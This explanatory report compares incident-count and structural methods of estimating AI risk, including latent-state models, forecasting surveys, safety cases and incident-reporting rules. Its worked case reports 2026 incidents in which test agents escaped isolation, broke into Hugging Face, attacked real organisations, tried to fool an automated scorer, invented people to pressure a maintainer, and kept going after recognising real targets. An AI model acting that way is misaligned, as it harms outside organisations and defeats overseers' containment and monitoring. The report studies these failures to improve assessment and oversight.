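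On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated. The two accidents killed 346 people. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* reports that the FAA completed another risk analysis on 12 March. The FAA grounded the fleet the next day. If the December rate had been right, the chance of two such crashes by then would have been about 1 in 700, so the rate was almost certainly too low.

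The December decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, but the FAA could have improved the estimate with information it already had or could have requested. John Cox, an accident investigator, told the House that the assumptions about pilots needed review after the first crash. He recommended comparing expected with actual crew performance early in any investigation, and searching the fleet's history for similar events that did not end in accidents. Unlike data from a single crash, such a search would show how many crews had faced the fault and coped.

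The National Academies later criticised the method for omitting uncertainty in the failure rate, which could mislead decision-makers. For the MAX, a range of expected crashes over the next seven months would have been more useful than a single estimate of 15.4 over the fleet's lifetime. An undated FAA draft policy would replace the 2011 policy behind the method but keep the method.

### Latent-state models

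The gamma-Poisson method assumes a constant rate, so an assessor has to adjust the estimate by hand when the system changes. Some recent proposals instead treat risk as a latent (hidden) state that can change over time, and infer it continuously from the system's behaviour.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides the hidden state into a fast part, which follows the system's interactions with its environment, and three slow parts, which represent the risk from its datasets, hardware and models. The method predicts what the system will do next and compares the prediction with what happens. It then infers which component could explain any difference, updates its model, and predicts again. Ratings of each component supply the priors, so structural knowledge enters much as it does through E's *a* and *b*. The method can also restrict a component when its estimated risk gets too high.

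Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone which component is responsible, and that their three-part split leaves out human oversight and external tools unless somebody adds them. This is a serious omission for an agent like E's, where the approval step matters as much as the model. They also describe work by Dixon, who uses a language model to estimate which of several hidden regimes an AI agent is operating in. Dixon's method is meant for decisions about financial portfolios and model risk, and does not adjust the agent's components.

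The evidence for CENTRY so far is mathematical. Banerjee and Raju prove several results, including some about false alarms and detection delays, each under stated assumptions, and give an illustrative example. They do not list a trial on a deployed system among their contributions.

Srivastava and Sah propose a simpler method that starts from a typical rate of harm for the industry and refines it as incidents accumulate. They have not tested this on real data either. Their update formula combines evidence from the failure and from the level of automation, but they assume that every harm involves a failure, so the failure term always equals 1 and does not affect the update.

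A latent-state model could detect gradual changes that E's assessor would miss, such as a slow rise in odd payments after a supplier changes its invoice format. It would be no better at detecting the currency flaw, because an agent that never receives a foreign invoice behaves as predicted whether or not it has the flaw. With no prediction error to update from, the estimate stays at the prior. For hazards that do show up in behaviour, a developer could run CENTRY and the gamma-Poisson method on the same six months of logs and compare their forecasts for the seventh.

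## A worked case: unauthorised access from AI test environments in 2026

Companies C, D and E are fictional, but in the summer of 2026 an assessor could have applied the same methods to real events. AI agents under test had acted against outside organisations, and some of these actions had gone unnoticed for about three months. Rates calculated from the published figures differ by a factor of about 1,900.

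All the events took place during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The tester switches off some of the model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do without them.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks, on agents it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through a shared service for installing software, which they also used as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

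Three outside researchers, two from the model-testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to real systems at three organisations. In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company, which happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. In another run, the model published a malicious software package that ran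 on 15 real systems. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the test environments. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

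### The count at each date

The table counts Hugging Face as one event and each of Anthropic's three incidents as one.

| Date | Events publicly known | What had also happened by then | What a design review could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 0 | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents | A partner's test machines could reach the internet |
| 31 May | 0 | OpenAI agents had reached the internet and written to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials | Agents meant to be isolated shared a service that was itself online |
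| 30 June | 0 | OpenAI agents had taken control of that service | Some ExploitGym tasks might be impossible |
| 16 July | 1, by an unknown model | OpenAI's agents were responsible for it | OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| 30 July | 4 | AISI's agents had targeted real people and projects | The agents had open internet access and no instructions limiting its use |

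AISI's report brought the public count to five on 4 August. The count had risen from zero in less than three weeks, mainly because people had started looking for incidents. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of opening the logs, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

At least four events had almost certainly happened by 23 July, when Anthropic began its review, or five counting OpenAI's activity in May. The public knew of only one. That suggests a reporting probability of about a fifth, but with a sample of five the 95% range runs from 0.5% to 72%.

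OpenAI's staff had seen more than the public had. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not need to stop. After the shared service failed in early July, OpenAI closed the known routes and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

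A precursor analysis on 27 June would have treated the shared service as a failed barrier and checked for other barriers between the agents and the outside world. It would also have raised the estimate of how often agents tried to get out. Closing the known routes changed the barrier but did not address the agents' attempts to get out.

A design review would probably not have found the particular flaws in the shared service, which the service's own developer did not know about. But the review could have found that the isolation depended on that service and that the service was online. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, notes that, by OpenAI's account, earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A clean incident record would therefore have been evidence about how persistent those models were, and much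 weaker evidence about the strength of the barrier.

### The rate in Anthropic's review

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 1 in 47,002, or 21 per million. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range would be about 4 to 62 per million. Counting the six runs instead gives 43 per million, with a range of 16 to 93.

But the incidents were not independent. All three involved one partner's environments and the same misunderstanding about internet access, and the coincidence of names accounts for four of the six runs. The sample size for estimating how often a test environment is left open by mistake is the number of separately configured environments, which is far smaller than 141,006. If Anthropic had used ten partners and one had left its machines online, the estimate would be 1 in 10, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%.

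Another problem with the denominator is that Anthropic does not say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. It describes them as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". A sealed run cannot produce an incident, whatever the model attempts. If only 1 run in 100 was open, the rate among open runs was 6 in 1,410, or 1 in 235. The number of failed attempts is missing, as it is from most of the incident reports in Bouke's audit.

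The incident count may also be too low. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The July rate stands if the fourth incident came from other runs, but if it came from the same 141,006 runs, the rate rises to 28 per million and the July review missed one incident in four.

### Why AISI's rate is so much higher

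Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The 8.2% rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006.

Internet access probably explains much of the difference. AISI deliberately gave it to every agent so that they could download tools. Anthropic meant most of its test environments to be offline. If 1 in 100 of Anthropic's runs had internet access, that alone would account for a factor of 100, leaving a factor of 19 unexplained.

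Different definitions of an event explain some of the remaining difference. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, including failed ones, so its list includes the rejected code and the invented identities. Few of the 19 actions, perhaps none, would have met Anthropic's definition.

AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, and the six runs in Anthropic's review lacked those filters too. The missing filters therefore explain little of the gap between the two rates, though they help explain why both might be higher than in ordinary use.

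The mix of models matters as well. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, made 43 of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, which leaves 44 for the other five models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The other five models had no events, but this is weak evidence that their rates are lower than Mythos 5's, since they averaged about nine runs each. A model with Mythos 5's rate would have a 12% chance of having no events in nine runs.

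The count depends heavily on the unit chosen. By OpenAI's figures, the attack on Hugging Face was one incident involving about 700 agents. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in total means between 20,000 and 100,000, then 0.7% to 3.5% of them took part. Because the message board linked these agents, their actions are much closer to one trial than to 700 independent ones. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

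### Applying the rates to ordinary use

Anthropic's rate would predict 43 runs with unauthorised access in a million ordinary tasks, and AISI's would predict 82,000 with an out-of-scope action, but an assessor should not use either figure.

The agents in the tests were assigned to break into systems, so one that attacked the wrong target was still doing the kind of task it had been given. An agent that answers customers' questions isn't asked to attack anything. Ordinary users also get the model with its filters on and with standing instructions that encourage it to stay within bounds. OpenAI measured part of this effect after the incident, in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym. The production instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This result applies to hacking tasks, and the reduction may be smaller in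 some cases.

The trigger may also be less common in ordinary use. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In at least two of the three incidents, Anthropic's models looked elsewhere after failing to reach the intended target, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Bouke's model shows that such tasks are dangerous for an agent that never stops. Anyone assessing a deployed agent should find out how often it faces impossible tasks and how it responds to them.

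The rate in ordinary use could still be above zero. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but two of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's cases had not noticed an intrusion, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that none occurred. Some real use also resembles the tests. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and their rate could be much closer than a typical customer's to the rate AISI found.

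### A configuration fault or a disposition

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The models had false information about their surroundings and attacked what they took to be part of the exercise. On this reading, the fault lay mainly in the barrier, *b*, and a correctly sealed environment would have prevented all three incidents.

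The runs contain evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The third model, the newest, stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Two of the models had only one run each, which is too few to show that newer models behave better.

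AISI's case is harder to attribute to a configuration fault because the internet access was deliberate. The faulty prompts contributed, but agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents, including AISI's, to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. noze reads the September assessment as contradicting the July explanation.

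Anthropic also tested one possible cause of this behaviour. It trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this tendency, but Anthropic only suspects that such training contributed to the real incidents.

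At OpenAI the two explanations are hard to separate because each affected the other. Agents found the message board and the route to the internet during training, in May and June. OpenAI's review found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed the surrounding systems more often and engaged in serious unauthorised communication more often, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A weak barrier in training may therefore have raised the attempt rate in July. An assessor who estimated *a* and *b* separately and multiplied them would have missed that link.

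The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. OpenAI says that looking for answers online was a primary driver, but the investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the investigators are right, keeping answers off the internet would have done little to prevent the attack. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to get round, so the attempt gained them nothing.

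This investigation covered only 7 to 13 July in depth and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. Before the investigation began, METR had called for independent root cause investigations with access to the models, staff and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

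IST lists three conditions present in all the cases: disabled safety filters, no real-time monitoring, and some path to the internet. An assessor could have checked for each of them before the first run. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls such tests "a spectacularly risky business" in a same-day post on Anthropic's review. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility. That order of events is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, of a publicity stunt.

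The evidence supports both explanations, to degrees that vary by case. Anthropic's incidents could not have happened without the open connection, but the connection does not explain why a model continued after recognising a real target. AISI's case depends more on the models' behaviour. At OpenAI, the models got past the barrier through skill and persistence, so a figure for *b* measured with weaker models would have been too low.

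### What the organisations changed

OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment and restricted internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also paused some training of its latest models and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

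Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it runs. It asked partners to keep tests offline by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, and confirm that the task is solvable. Prompts should now give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). AISI is adding network controls, real-time monitoring and similar checks on its tasks, and is auditing its past tests.

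Offline testing and blocking reduce *b*, while solvable tasks and training models to stop safely should reduce *d*. Monitoring and audits raise the reporting probability, so the number of recorded events could rise while the hazard falls. An estimate for the new arrangements should give little weight to the old runs.

Suppose a tester plans 1,000 runs under the new rules. The tester thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that an unnoticed path to the internet remains, and uses AISI's 8% as the rate of out-of-scope runs if it does:

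1,000 × 1/20 × 0.08 = 4 runs

Anthropic's average rate would give 0.04, a hundredth as many. The tester has a 95% chance of seeing no such runs and a 5% chance of seeing about 80, so neither number is a likely result. Better checks on the isolation would make the bad outcome less likely. If it did happen, a monitor that halted the whole test at the first out-of-scope action would greatly reduce the number of such runs, because at a rate of 8% the first would come after about a dozen runs.

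## How forecasters and safety teams use the two

The assessors at C and E each estimated one kind of harm from one system. Forecasters usually ask a broader question, such as whether AI will cause a disaster anywhere by 2050. A developer's safety team has to decide whether to release a particular model, and the law may require the developer to report what goes wrong afterwards. They all rely partly on records of past harm and partly on reasoning about how harm could happen.

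### How forecasters reach a number

A base-rate forecast starts from how often similar events have happened. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths by the end of 2050, and finds no such event in the past ten years. If the forecaster initially treats every annual probability as equally likely, the chance of at least one event in the next 24 years is 69%. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 45%.

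The answer also depends on which past events a forecaster counts. Few people would call the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software AI. But a forecaster who included the aircraft's two crashes would have two events in ten years instead of none, and at that rate another by 2050 is almost certain.

Forecasters use causal decomposition, which works like a fault tree except that nobody can test the steps. A forecaster might put the chance that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a region's hospitals at 1 in 10 a year, and the chance that such a shutdown kills 50 people at 1 in 20. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% chance a year of 50 deaths by this path, or 11% by 2050. Four more independent, equally likely paths would bring the total to 45%, so the forecast depends heavily on how many paths the forecaster thinks of.

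A panel pools many such forecasts, usually by taking the median. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.5%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating, but it would still be 2% if the fifth person said 90%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

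The choice of panellists can matter more than the pooling rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A median across both groups would mostly reflect how many people the organisers had invited from each.

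### The Wave 9 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters to estimate the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters are people with very accurate records in past forecasting tournaments.

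Experts and superforecasters also forecast the timing. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives the approximate values in the first two columns below.

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Median superforecaster | 18% | 35% | 70% |
| Median member of the public | | | 35% |

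The experts' figures imply an annual chance of roughly 3% to 5%, with no steep rise. If the use of AI grows a lot by 2050, as most people expect, a flat annual chance means the hazard per use must fall about as fast as use grows. Some panellists may believe that, but others may not have checked what their answers imply.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. These are all causal paths, and the published reasons for other answers are mostly causal too. On the risk of a global catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of the world's population.

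On another question, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected it sooner pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capability had arrived. Their evidence was a developer's judgement about a model rather than a count of harms.

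The cybercrime question has the best historical record. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Six more years of growth at that rate would take them to about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so even the higher forecast is below the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents expected AI-enabled deception to drive losses up, which makes the gap more puzzling. They may have thought recent growth was unusual, or anchored on the latest figure.

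### Whether July changed anyone's mind

The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A clean comparison of opinion before and after the break-in would require asking the same people the same questions again, but the institute had planned to cover the benefits of AI in the next wave.

The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts by AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, with AI as the immediate cause. On 10 September their median was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The experts had given 0.3% and 2% before July. The higher figures cannot be attributed to the July incidents because the earlier forecasts came from experts and the later ones from models. The models' forecasts for 2050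 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that one AI lab leader became substantially more worried about losing control after the Hugging Face incident. This evidence comes from only one person, who is unnamed and was at a conference about AI's risks.

The same project also links benchmark results to risk. The models first forecast the top score six months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and their median forecast was 176. Each model then forecast the risk again, assuming a higher score that it had given a 25% chance of being exceeded. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

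This is expert elicitation with models in place of experts. It makes the assumed link between capability and harm explicit, so others can dispute it. But no catastrophe has occurred at any score, so there is no data to check 1.42 against. The four models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among four people working separately.

### How far to trust these forecasts

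*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probability estimates of human extinction do not come from a validated model or method, unlike most quantitative forecasts that policymakers see. It adds that a government has to justify its restrictions to the public, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is still a poor justification. One of the essay's writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and values the work.

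The objection applies less to the 50-death question, because people can eventually check the answer. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which are observable. That might work if both have the same causes. BP's falling injury rate did not indicate its risk of an explosion, and a forecaster who is accurate about chatbot fraud may know little about engineered pandemics.

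Forecasts are also hard to compare when they define "catastrophic" differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if the 18 areas were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they overlapped completely. The other panel's experts gave about a 16% chance of an event with 50 deaths by 2031. The two panels' estimates are compatible only if the areas overlap heavily or "catastrophic" covers much smaller harms in one survey than in the other. Anyone who quotes such a figure should state the size of the event as well as the deadline.

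### Attaching a probability to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine one whose main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it. The first is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and test results support these two.

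Barrett, Fox and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building such arguments and looking for doubts about them. Its users can express their confidence in the main claim as a probability. They first assign a probability to each component at the bottom of the argument, then combine these in one of two ways:

- **Product:** multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent.
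- **Sum of doubts:** add up the chances that each component is wrong, and subtract the total from 1.

If all seven components of an argument fragment must be true, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%, and adding the seven doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or 4.9%. If the team were only 95% sure of each component, its confidence in the whole would be 70% by multiplying confidences and 65% by adding doubts. An argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

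Two barriers that share a fault are weaker than they look, because only one has to work and the fault can defeat both. Dependence can have the opposite effect in this argument, where every component has to be true. If the doubts all come from one questionable test, they overlap, and confidence in the whole could be as high as 99.3%. When a team gives two separate arguments for the same claim and either would be enough, the arguments are more like barriers. Two arguments at 90% each leave a 1% doubt if they are independent, but up to 10% if both depend on the same test.

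Barrett and colleagues doubt that teams can reach 99.3% on components that involve predictions. They also try a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They use language models instead of experts, which makes the exercise easier to reproduce. But the estimates can still be wrong, and they may reflect the blind spots of the developer that trained the model. For that reason, their proposal to have outsiders search for flaws in the argument seems more useful.

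A system can have a high average hazard even if its developer is confident that the hazard is low. Suppose E is 95% confident that its agent makes a wrongful payment in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, but the rate might be 1 in 100 if E's safety case is wrong. The remaining 5% then adds 0.05 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, to the average hazard. This is 50 times the limit E claimed. For a severe harm, most of the expected loss may come from the possibility that the safety case is wrong, so E should report what could happen if it is, as well as how unlikely it thinks that is.

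### Reading a developer's conclusions

Barrett and colleagues distinguish their inability argument from control and trustworthiness arguments. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and relies on barriers to stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but will not. Capability tests support an inability argument, and tests of the barriers support a control argument. A trustworthiness argument depends on how the model behaves, so developers are most tempted to support it with a record free of incidents.

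A reader can sort the conclusions in a risk report by working out how the developer would have learned that each one was false. If a test would have failed, the conclusion rests on testing. If the developer would have learned only from a complaint or an alert, the conclusion rests on the absence of incidents, and the report should state the exposure and the chance that an incident would have been detected.

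Statements about the July incidents include both structural hazard estimates and incident counts. OpenAI's figure for the effect of its production instructions and software came from experiments. AISI's statement that it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing rests on a lack of reports, which is weaker evidence. Anthropic's count of three incidents came from staff searching the logs instead of waiting for complaints.

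Evidence cannot show that a risk is acceptable unless someone has defined what is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The study scores only written policies, so a company's practice could be better or worse. It also judges a young industry by the standards of much older ones. Still, a policy that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores do not simply mean that the criteria are impossible to meet.

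### What sets off a reporting rule

Laws and emergency procedures have to turn this evidence into a decision. Some rules apply once a given amount of harm has occurred. Others apply when a dangerous condition exists, such as a model with a particular capability or a barrier that has failed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compare several:

| Rule | What sets it off | Harm required first? |
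|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes |
| SB 53, stolen model weights | A theft that leads to death, injury or property damage | Yes |
| SB 53, deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Harm in one of four categories | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights |
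| International Health Regulations | Any case of certain diseases, such as smallpox | One case is enough |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer may discover the theft at once but never see what the thief does next. A rule that applies only after an injury therefore depends on information the developer may not have.

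In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event with nearly the same thresholds as SB 53, because some AI laws use them. The Wave 9 question had a similar threshold for deaths but a damage threshold 100 times as high. At the annual chance the Wave 9 experts implied, an event that large would happen about once in 20 to 30 years, so a regulator that waited for one would learn very little in the meantime.

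### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues built their own set of eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether several small incidents share a root cause, and how severe the harm is. An event is classified as "escalate" if it needs an international response, "alert" if it calls for sharing information, or "discard". Some events, such as the loss of control over a model, go straight to "escalate" before any harm occurs.

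Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three led to no action. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign, which had a clear sequence of events and an identifiable role for AI, but less well for *standing conditions*, harms that continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end.

OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would pass a threshold for severe harm, and it may be impossible to tell whether a given person would have been well without the chatbot. A rule written for separate events either never applies to an ongoing pattern like this or always applies, and neither helps a regulator decide when to act.

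Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, a method banks use to detect fraud. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report abnormal changes. In a random sample of a million users, a rate of 0.07% would produce about 700 cases, give or take about 50 by chance. A rise to 0.08% would produce 800 cases, which would be noticeable within a week. Public incident records are far too sparse for this, so the data would have to come from developers.

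A rule based only on change would miss a harm that was high and steady. If 500,000 people were affected every week when monitoring began, that number would become the baseline. A tolerance therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, and someone other than the developer should help set it.

Gomez and colleagues both chose the incidents for the test and judged the results. They included no sample of harmless events, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms. Two of the escalated incidents, the chatbot harms and a large number of sexualised deepfakes, did not reach the required severity in any single category. They qualified only after the team assessed many small harms together. The criteria have no set method for adding up harm across categories, so another team might well have classified these incidents differently.

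### Hugging Face and California's threshold

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. This may be because most of the triggers in SB 53 require physical injury or property damage, and a break-in to a computer system may cause neither. The deception trigger is less clear-cut. OpenAI's agents did get round its controls, but officials would have had to decide whether the agents deceived the company in doing so.

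OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but according to a GovAI brief, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

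At Company D, a condition-based rule could apply much sooner than one that required an incident. The expected rate is 0.2 incidents a quarter, so a rule that required an incident would take five quarters on average to apply. If people noticed only a fifth of incidents, it would take an average of 25 quarters, or more than six years. A rule that covered broken barriers would have applied on the first day that D's network filter was off.

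### The case for harm-based triggers

Harm is easier to verify than danger. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares conditions that might allow countries to relax a treaty on AI development. He rates the absence of AI incidents high for verifiability and medium for accuracy. Progress in safety research and preparedness gets the opposite ratings, because it is closer to what matters but harder to establish. Courts and insurers already have ways to measure damage, though they may struggle to decide whether the AI, its user or its maker was responsible.

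Finke discusses when to lift restrictions, and he regards a clean record as weak evidence for doing so. Systems that are safe under a treaty's limits might not be safe without them. He also warns that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately. A company that wanted them lifted could stop looking for incidents.

The argument from verifiability is stronger when the question is whether to impose a restriction. A company can dispute a capability test or a forecast for months, but 60 deaths that investigators have traced to its product are much harder to dispute. A government can also explain a restriction based on those deaths to people who reject every forecast of AI risk. Capability triggers can also give false alarms. In Hong and colleagues' trial, beginners with access to AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks than beginners without it, even though models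 had outscored experts on tests of laboratory knowledge.

The cost of the response helps decide which kind of trigger to use. Suppose an incident would cost $100 million. Filing a report costs $10,000 in staff time and has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a fix that would prevent the incident. The report is worth filing if the chance of the incident is above 1 in 1,000, and a broken barrier could easily justify an estimate that high. A pause that costs $20 million and would certainly prevent the incident is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 5, so a regulator could reasonably demand a serious near miss or actual harm first.

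If the possible loss is $100 billion instead, the same pause is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 5,000. A harm-based trigger would come too late to prevent the first such loss, and a clean record would offer little reassurance, because ruling out a chance that small takes about 15,000 clean trials. For harms of that size, the decision to pause must rest mainly on design analysis, tests and precursors.
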